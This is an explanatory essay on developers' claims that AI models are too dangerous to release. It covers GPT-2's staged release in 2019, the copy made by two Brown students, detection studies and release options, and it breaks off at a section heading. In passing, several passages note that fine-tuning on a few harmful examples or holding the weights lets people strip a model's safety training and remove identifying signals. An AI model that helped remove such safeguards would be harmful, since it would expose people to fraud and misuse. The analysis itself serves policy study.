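# "Too dangerous to release": the claim about AI models and the precedent argument against it

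## How GPT-2 came to be called too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a computer program that continues any text a user gives it. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that the program was "too dangerous to release", and people kept using the phrase. A *danger claim* is a developer's public statement that a model could do too much harm to be released. Critics of OpenAI's claim about GPT-2 raised the *precedent argument*, which is that if the public accepts a danger claim on the developer's word, any developer can make one, truly or falsely, and outsiders cannot tell which.

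### Weights and open publication

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. To write, it picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or *weights*, a long list of numbers that start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction at each point in a large body of text with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and the full version has 1.5 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

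The code that runs such a model is short, and the results of training are stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller body of text so that it writes, say, product reviews. Once the weights are on the internet, the developer cannot take them back. An outsider who has only the research paper can still rebuild the model, but has to write or borrow the training code, gather the text and pay for the computing. Withholding the weights therefore delays outsiders, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the model is to rebuild.

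In 2019 AI researchers expected labs to release their work in full, including trained models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the day after the GPT-2 announcement that OpenAI's decision was unusual because the field is "usually extremely open" about sharing them (Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). Researchers shared models so that other groups could check results and build their own systems from the published weights without paying for the training again. OpenAI also normally published its research, as TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* noted. But in its Charter, a statement of principles from the year before, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

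### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February it published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset.

The full model could produce a page or more of coherent prose in the style of whatever text a user gave it, from news reports to fantasy, but its output was erratic. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that appeared often in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and it did worse on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's staff acknowledged in a footnote that they had chosen the printed samples by hand. VentureBeat reported that the model set records on seven of eight standard language benchmarks,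 although OpenAI called its results on tasks such as summarising and translating "far from state-of-the-art".

At the top of the post, OpenAI gave its reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Further down, it cited concern about people using large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People already did all four by hand, and the worry was that language models would let them do so more cheaply and in greater volume.

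OpenAI described both the withholding and its public discussion of it as an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Biotechnology and computer security already had debates about publication norms, and OpenAI hoped the case would start one in AI. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish the results, but expected that holding back would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give other people more time to think about the consequences.

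### The briefing and the headlines

Journalists heard about GPT-2 before most researchers did. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected reporters under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time, so many stories appeared at once on 14 February. Some outlets also got limited access to a demonstration version, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). The Guardian's reporter gave the model the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got back a plausible continuation that moved the scene to a school in rural China. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. OpenAI had shown drafts of its post to outside readers, including the academics Sam Bowman and Ryan Calo, but this did not in itself let them test the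 model.

The Guardian's headline that day used the word "may", and Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019) reproduced it, including the ending "say creators". BetaNews' *Fake news* also kept the "may", but Cockburn (2019) dropped it the next day in The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019) attributed the judgement to the scientists, while Wired's headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", attributed it to nobody. A commentary on Zeus News explained the spread by saying that nearly every news site ran a version of the story paraphrased from the first few articles. In November, when the security company Sophos (2019) reported the final release, it stated as background that the creators had "initially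 deemed" the algorithm too dangerous to release.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's own documents, including the February announcement, the May update, the August and November posts, and the long report that OpenAI and its partners published that year. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, came closest to saying it in interviews. He told MIT Technology Review that the staff had found it possible to generate "malicious-esque content quite easily", a remark that TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) repeated. In comments that BetaNews printed, he said that nobody can foresee everything a model can do, so "you have to prod it to see what it can do", and that many people outside OpenAI would be better at imagining the malicious uses.

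OpenAI's representatives later said they had never meant reporters to believe that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. They said they were only not completely sure that it wasn't, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. The Next Web, which reported this, still put much of the blame on OpenAI because the company's email had mixed the news about GPT-2 with a discussion of the ethics of releasing AI systems at all.

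The headlines were a fair guess at what OpenAI thought, because a laboratory that withholds a model and cites misuse as the reason has judged that releasing it is too risky for now. But they left out OpenAI's uncertainty. Its position was that it could not yet rule out serious harm, while a reader of "too dangerous to release, say creators" would reasonably suppose that it had found serious harm.

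### From 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion

OpenAI reversed the decision in steps. In May it published the next larger model and called the procedure *staged release*, which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest, with time between them to study how people used each one. It also began sharing the two largest models with selected outside researchers.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
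| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter | Sample outputs from all four sizes; part of the training text; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | half | First version of the report on social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | all | Code; a stronger detector; the updated report |

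(OpenAI's posts from the first half of the year list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the later figures are now standard.) The last step came on 5 November, and Synced (2019) reported it the same day.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI decided on staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report by OpenAI and its partners, describes it as OpenAI's choice from the outset. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May. The February post supports the second account, at least on the public record, because in it OpenAI released one small model and promised a discussion but gave no schedule for releasing the rest.

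OpenAI justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May by saying it believed many groups could already train an equivalent. It judged the model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one. It also considered the human effort needed to get usable text, signs of misuse, demand for legitimate uses and the views of outside experts, and admitted it was uncertain about some of these.

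### What OpenAI and its partners tested

OpenAI gave four university groups access to the larger models. Cornell studied whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied extremist uses, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI wrote the standard agreement, which limited use to research, required a progress update every four weeks, and gave the company 30 days to review a manuscript before submission. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

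Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain surveyed readers on whether they found GPT-2's articles credible. In the early rounds, a person first picked the best outputs, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

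The follow-up used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

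The gap between the two largest models was small enough to be due to chance. The best stories improved somewhat, with 19 of 200 readers giving the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Many readers complained that they could not follow the stories' logic. One noticed that a story from the smallest of the three models described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but none indicated that a machine might have written the text. Readers tended to explain away errors if the story seemed plausible overall, and plausibility varied less with model size than accuracy did.

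OpenAI wrote in November that these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, since it was only a slight improvement over the 774-million-parameter version. The comparison had changed since August, so this may not have been a change of mind. The earlier survey compared machine text with real journalism, and the machine text came uncomfortably close. The follow-up compared the full model with one OpenAI had already published, and reported no score for a genuine article. It is good evidence that releasing the full model would add little to what was already available, but it cannot show that the harm from what was already available was small.

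OpenAI also tested whether software could distinguish the model's writing from a person's. Half the samples came from web pages and half from the model, so guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier based only on the frequency of words and word pairs identified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when OpenAI restricted the generator to the 40 most likely words at each step, a common setting that makes text smoother and more uniform. The best detector was RoBERTa, a separate language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the task, which scored about 95% on text from the full GPT-2.

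That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. A detector that mistook 5% of human writing for machine output would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts. The person generating the text can also choose settings the detector wasn't trained on. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained only on text with the 40-word restriction were about 99% accurate on similar text, but roughly 50% accurate, no better than chance, on text generated without it. Training on a mixture of the two fixed most of that weakness. Fine-tuning the generator also made detection harder, and the accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler detectors dropped to 76% after the company trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

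The Middlebury researchers tried misusing GPT-2 themselves. They fine-tuned four copies, one each on white-supremacist manifestos, jihadist speeches, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings, and had each produce about 50 passages from the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The passages used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the ideology, with lapses such as a passage from the white-supremacist copy that argued for destroying Christianity. An existing fake-news detector missed most of this text, although it almost never labeled human writing as machine-written. The capability that OpenAI had worried about therefore existed in a rough form, and a small research team could produce it.

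OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no working code. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. OpenAI attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement, which means that publicity about the danger had drawn some of the interest in misuse. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

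The search covered open forums, where amateurs discuss their plans but intelligence services do not. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe state-backed groups or sophisticated criminals, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The full model was also unavailable for most of those nine months, so no one could misuse it during that time. The finding lowered the estimate of danger from unskilled users, as Solaiman and colleagues concluded, but barely changed the estimate for state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals.

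### The copy from Brown University

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, 1.5 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built one and decided to keep it private. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put theirs online.

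Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that they took the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not published its dataset but had described how it was built, by following the links in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. The students collected the pages themselves, removed duplicates and very short documents, and also published the collection. They estimated that the cloud computing for the training was worth about $50,000. Google supplied it, which they noted was not an endorsement. Neither student had worked on language modelling before.

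The copy was trained on different text from the original, and the students tried without success to reach OpenAI's researchers about details of the evaluation. But the copy predicted unseen text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests. That is the relevant measure for judging whether withholding the weights had kept others from getting the capability.

They published their copy because it had been so easy to make. They reasoned that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if copying the model took rare expertise, and since two newcomers had just copied it, many others could too. They also argued that defenders needed a large language model, because such models were the best tools available for recognising text from other large language models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

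From then on, anyone who wanted a model of GPT-2's full size could download one, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI wrote in its November report that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could replicate the results whatever it did. Others had released larger models in the meantime, and by the end OpenAI's staged release served more to demonstrate the process than to prevent misuse. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

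### How OpenAI's people later described it

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 kept falling. In 2024, training the smallest version from scratch, which OpenAI had published on the first day, took 90 minutes and about $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, looking back on the decision that year. He drew on a lesson from financial traders that a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

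OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a different account in 2025. It attributed the company's handling of GPT-2 to an older view that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person) would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, publicly objected. He wrote that no part of the decision had rested on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care at the time (reported by Nolan).

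The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. The February announcement discusses fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, but not general intelligence or sudden jumps. The idea of practice appeared within months, however. In August 2019, Clark told MIT Technology Review that if the field ever built artificial general intelligence, it would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was making one because none existed.

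## What the claim asserts and what can be withheld

"This model is too dangerous to release" sounds like one judgement, but a developer who says it makes five assertions:

1. The model can do a certain thing.
2. People would use that ability to do harm.
3. The harm would exceed what existing tools already allow.
4. Withholding the model would prevent the harm or delay it.
5. The benefits lost by withholding the model are smaller than the harm avoided.

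A developer can test what its model does in its own laboratory. The other four assertions depend on criminals, rival developers and the people who would have used the model for good, and the developer may know little more about these people than anyone else.

### An invented voice-cloning model

Suppose a company trains a model that copies a person's voice from ten seconds of recorded speech. It announces that the model is too dangerous to release, because fraudsters would phone people in the voices of their relatives and ask for money. Any of the five assertions could be false while others are true.

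The model might not do what the company says. Perhaps the company made its samples from studio recordings and picked the best, and a clip from a noisy phone video produces a voice that no relative would recognise. In that case, fraudsters would still want the tool the company described, but this model would not give it to them.

Criminals may also ignore a model that works. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, use voice cloning as their main example of how a capability leads to harm. Criminals have to know about the capability, believe it would help them, turn it into a working tool, and find that it pays well enough to keep using. Much of this depends on things outside the model, such as whether phone fraud is already an organised trade that could easily adopt cloned voices, and whether callers can fake the number they ring from (in the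 United States in 2019 they easily could). Some capabilities never get that far. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone building an easy-to-use product from it. But Ovadya and Whittlestone warn against being reassured by a lack of misuse so far, since a capability may be one step away from wide use, and wide access is very hard to reverse.

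The model might also work and attract fraudsters but add no harm, because free programs already clone voices just as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. To estimate it, an analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, show evidence of added risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. The paper checks seven published studies of misuse against this list and finds six incomplete. Its own preliminary estimates put the marginal risk of open-weight models at low for automated searches for software flaws, and at considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have become far better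 at finding flaws since then.

One weakness of comparing a model with existing tools is that each release becomes an existing tool for the next comparison. OpenAI's final GPT-2 release in November 2019 looked like a small step partly because it had published a model half the size in August. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

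Next, suppose the voice model is far better than anything available, but a rival will publish an equally good one next month. Withholding it delays public access to that capability by a month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous for open-weight release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore whether others will publish and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise everyone can justify publishing by saying that somebody else will. Their approach is a good way to choose a rule for the field, but if the rival ignores the rule, withholding the model still delays access by only a month.

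Finally, the company could be right about all of this and still be wrong to withhold the model, if the benefits of releasing it outweigh the harm. People who are losing their speech to illness could use it to keep their own voices, and film studios could dub actors into other languages. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework does not weigh such benefits against the risk, and Shevlane and Dafoe also set them aside. Measurement alone cannot settle whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because somebody has to decide how much fraud is acceptable for a given number of people to keep their voices.

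A developer can be fairly confident of each assertion without being confident of the whole claim. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. A developer may still reasonably withhold a model at those odds if the possible harm is severe enough. OpenAI made this kind of case for withholding GPT-2.

### Release of what, to whom, for how long?

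The word "release" also covers several decisions. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) separates the decision whether to publish into five questions: what the options are, when to use each, what process should govern the choice, who should take part in it, and who should manage and pay for it all. The paper divides the options by content, timing and distribution. The voice-cloning company could publish a paper, the code, the training recordings, a weak version of the model or the full weights. It could publish immediately, after a fixed delay, after a review every two months, or when somebody else publishes an equivalent. It could give access to everyone, to approved applicants or to a group of trusted laboratories.

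Whittlestone and Ovadya add that, despite the field's openness, few AI researchers always published a complete working system. Researchers often left out models, data or code for practical and commercial reasons. The decision on GPT-2 was therefore unusual mainly for the reason OpenAI gave.

A company that publishes only a warning still releases information. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the risk this creates an *attention hazard*. For example, a warning about voice cloning tells fraudsters that it now works, including some who may not have thought of it. But phone companies may need the same publicity before they will spend money on making numbers harder to fake.

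*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options from closed to open. Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and by 2023 worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Her examples show how developers first released each system.

| Method | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
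| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Staged release | More over time | Whether and when to take the next step | GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A website or app where they type requests | Filters, monitoring, who keeps access | The image generator Midjourney |
| Access through an API (a connection for other people's programs) | Automated requests, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on volume | GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2 |
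| Downloadable | The weights | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

Internal use belongs in the top row. Vetted access has no row because Solaiman treats it as a separate choice. A developer can restrict a website, an API or a download to approved people. The restriction works best when the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can then cancel an account, but approved users who have downloaded the weights can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days.

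Whether the voice model is too dangerous to release may depend on how it is released. On a hosted service, the company could require the person whose voice is being copied to read set phrases aloud, as the voice-cloning company Lyrebird did in 2019, and could hide an identifying signal in every recording. A fraudster who has the weights can skip the consent check and, as Tse and colleagues note, remove or get around the signal. They conclude that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They write that the question is often "which release channel is appropriate rather than whether to release at ...".

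However, a more open model is not always easier to misuse. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. Anyone could download the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but running it on their own machines took at least $200,000 worth of processors. A criminal with no technical skill can use a closed model through a simple chat window. Cost protects less than the $200,000 figure suggests, because users can rent computing by the hour, and one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy or offer it to everyone else through a chat window.

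### Staged release, safeguards and trade secrets

A developer that releases a model in stages expects to publish it eventually. It claims only that the model is too dangerous to release now, or that it does not yet know whether it is. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it described as highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security companies tried the model first under controlled conditions, then more users got access through a hosted service, and the weights came last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

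This was a narrow danger claim. It covered only the weights, for two weeks, and customers could still use the model through Z.ai. The company said it would spend the time testing and strengthening its controls, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Stronger refusals would therefore give little lasting protection, but any software flaws that the security partners found and fixed in those two weeks would stay fixed.

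OpenAI and Anthropic set no such end date. Both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

A developer can also release a model to everyone with safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names in June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which passes requests on certain risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic set this filter cautiously and expected it to catch some harmless requests, but to act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply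 for the less restricted version. Anthropic thus claimed that the model was dangerous without its safeguards and released it with them, which is consistent as long as the safeguards work.

A company that keeps a model secret to stay ahead of its competitors, and says so, isn't claiming that the model is dangerous. But Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* attributes the restrictions on recent leading models to both commercial concerns and growing concern about misuse. Withholding the weights stops criminals from removing the safeguards and rivals from running the model, so outsiders can't infer the motive from that decision alone.

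Solaiman lists misuse among the reasons for withholding training code and settings, which would help somebody rebuild the model. The reasons she lists for withholding test results and documentation of the training data, which help outsiders judge the risks, are intellectual property, consent and privacy. A developer that cites danger as its reason for withholding a model needs a further reason to withhold the test results.

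### The comparison with software flaws

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, or *patch*, and then publishes the details. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security field's term for this practice. The team behind Grover, the model that the Brown students adapted, also drew on computer security to defend publishing, on much the same grounds as the students. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models harmless. He later accepted that they posed dangers, and gave this as a reason to publish his own team's model at once, so that researchers could prepare.

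Shevlane and Dafoe examine whether these arguments carry over to AI by asking whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. It most helps attackers who can use a result but could not have produced it. Releasing weights matters most to people who could not afford to train the model, while releasing code matters most to people who could not have written it. Defenders benefit if the knowledge is new to them, if more people start working on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

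Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Attackers often find them independently, so secrecy protects little. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it over the internet. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand in each building.

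Fake voices and fake text exploit habits that people have good reason to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, and they can't give up that habit without losing something useful. The same is true of trusting what they read. A reader who learns that any article may be machine-written can trust less, but will then also disbelieve true reports, and has to make the effort again with every article.

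Automatic detection is the nearest thing to a patch, but it has weaknesses besides the error rates that OpenAI measured. The Grover team found that if a forger first uses the detector to discard the articles it catches, it does worse on the rest until it is retrained on many such examples. A detector for cloned voices would have to listen to people's telephone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't conclude that such research should stay secret, since its other benefits may outweigh the added misuse.

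Their argument is strongest for models that imitate people. It is weaker for models that find software flaws, because programmers can patch the flaws. Z.ai reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But publishing a model's weights goes further than disclosing the flaws it has found, because anyone can then use the model to find more, including in programs that no defender has yet checked. Letting defenders use the model first helps only if they have time to act on what it finds. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the usual delay before publishing a single software flaw was about a month. Z.ai allowed about half that for GLM-5.3.

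## The precedent argument, premise by premise

Critics of OpenAI's decision made their case in tweets, interviews and blog posts, and most raised several complaints at once. One complaint applied to danger claims in general, whichever developer makes them. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Outsiders cannot check a danger claim about a model that they cannot examine.
2. The claim brings the developer attention, prestige or commercial protection.
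3. If people accept an unchecked claim from one respected developer, other developers will make the same claim.
4. Some of those claims will be false or inflated. They will damage science and make people less likely to believe true warnings.

Therefore, people should not accept the withholding of a model on the developer's word alone.

This version of the argument combines points from several critics, because none of them set it out in full. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, came closest in February 2019. It complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything close to a rigorous assessment. Because journalists had used the model but the public had not, EFF found it hard to say how advanced or frightening the model was. It also warned that when a respected laboratory breaks with open publication on its own authority,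 large corporate laboratories may start to think they can do the same. These points cover premises 1 and 3, and EFF touched on premise 2 when it noted that private laboratories already had reasons to hold back proprietary data and code.

EFF predicted that laboratories would publish less, but not that they would lie. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made that prediction in *OpenAI*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zhang told OpenAI that "even if you do not lie, others will", and that without a way to verify results, neither researchers nor the public could tell the difference. He was writing about research results in general, and he expected everyone to believe OpenAI's because the company had earned its reputation by publishing work that others could check. The same reasoning applies to claims that a model is dangerous, except that a developer who makes such a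 claim can use the danger as an excuse for not letting others check it.

### Three objections that critics mixed with it

Some critics thought that GPT-2 was harmless. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent (2019), a reporter for The Verge, that people who spread fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories and don't need a language model. He added that spam filters check the sender's internet address and other signals as well as the text. Zhang judged that none of OpenAI's published samples was good enough for a criminal to use directly. He also expected readers to grow sceptical of machine-written text, as they had of photographs once everyone knew about Photoshop. If Rao and Zhang were right, OpenAI's claim was false, but the next developer's claim could still be true. The precedent argument would also stand if GPT-2 had turned out to be dangerous, since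 the public could not have known that in February 2019.

Others thought withholding the model was futile. Howard estimated that the computing to reproduce it would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, while many small organisations could not. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine-learning research at NVIDIA, made the same point about governments to Vincent. Zachary Lipton, the machine-learning researcher who wrote the commentary on Zeus News, was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to presume it was "somehow special". He thought tens of laboratories could have produced the same work within a month or two. A reader replied that OpenAI had admitted this and only hoped to gain some time. Lipton answered that trying to address a question is not the same as answering it convincingly.

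People often made the futility objection and the precedent argument together, but the conditions that strengthen one weaken the other. If other laboratories can rebuild a model within months, they will soon find out whether it is as dangerous as its developer said. A false claim lasts longest when nobody else can build the model, so the precedent argument is strongest in the cases where withholding works.

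The third objection was that science should be open. Anandkumar said OpenAI's decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage", and wrote in a blog post that the company was making research "more closed and inaccessible". She would have had the same complaint even if OpenAI had proved that the model was dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, criticised the field for treating access to AI as an inherent good.

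The precedent argument does not depend on any of this. If a few independent testers examined a withheld model in private and confirmed the danger, that would fully meet the argument's requirement, even though an academic who wanted to build on the model would be no better off.

### Can outsiders check the claim?

Rao's most lasting criticism was that OpenAI had used the words "too dangerous" casually, without spending enough time proving them. The words were the newspapers', but the complaint about proof applies to what OpenAI did write. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, admitted that outsiders "have to take OpenAI at their word" about its motives. He found this easy because he had been an intern there and knew many of the people, but most readers had no such connection.

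But Lowe's own post shows how much an outsider could check. OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each selected sample had taken. It did not say how many opening passages it had tried, so Lowe could not tell whether it had picked the few subjects on which the model did well. He could still see from the unselected samples roughly how good the model was.

So premise 1 is too strong if it means that outsiders can learn nothing, because a developer can publish evidence without publishing the model. Monarch (2019), in *Should I Open-Source My Model?*, proposed an obvious test of whether software could distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing. He thought OpenAI could do this in a couple of days, and faulted the company for not doing so. He also wanted developers to specify whom withholding a model would stop. OpenAI might have written, for instance,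 that it expected to deter lone troublemakers but not a large group of state scientists. OpenAI did publish detection results later that year. Such figures still come from the developer, but unlike a bare statement that a model is too dangerous, they are specific enough for someone who later gets the model to prove them wrong.

Access to the model also comes in degrees. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, Shevlane reports that OpenAI offered limited access to the university team that later built Grover. The researchers could have typed requests into a demonstration of the second- or third-largest GPT-2, but they would not have had the weights or been able to change how the program chose its words. They decided they could not do their research on those terms and trained their own model. The Brown students who copied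 GPT-2 had also wanted to study it at first and had not got access. OpenAI restricted access to limit the model's spread, but in both cases the restriction helped to produce another model.

A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he doubts other people's advances until he can probe them himself. Open publication lets the whole field do this, but he noted that once everyone has the model and has established that criminals can misuse it, "it's too late". Giving the model only to a small group of outside testers avoids this problem, but everyone else then has to trust the testers.

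Even full access would settle only part of a claim that a model is dangerous. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that nobody in the AI community had any idea how to think about somebody using the model to topple governments in East Africa, but that disinformation specialists did. Outsiders can study such questions without the model, sometimes better than its developer can.

Anyone who refuses to take a developer's word that a model is too dangerous to release has the same reason to refuse its word that a model is safe enough to publish. Before releasing its text generator CTRL in 2019, the software company Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, who gave it a list of questions about possible harms. Salesforce answered them privately and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The difference is that outsiders can test a model once it has been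 released, though nobody can then take it back.

To test premise 1, people whom the developers neither choose nor pay could examine several withheld models and compare their findings with the developers' announcements. If they can usually reach a firm verdict, the premise reflects developers' choices about access rather than a fixed limit on what outsiders can know.

### What a developer gains

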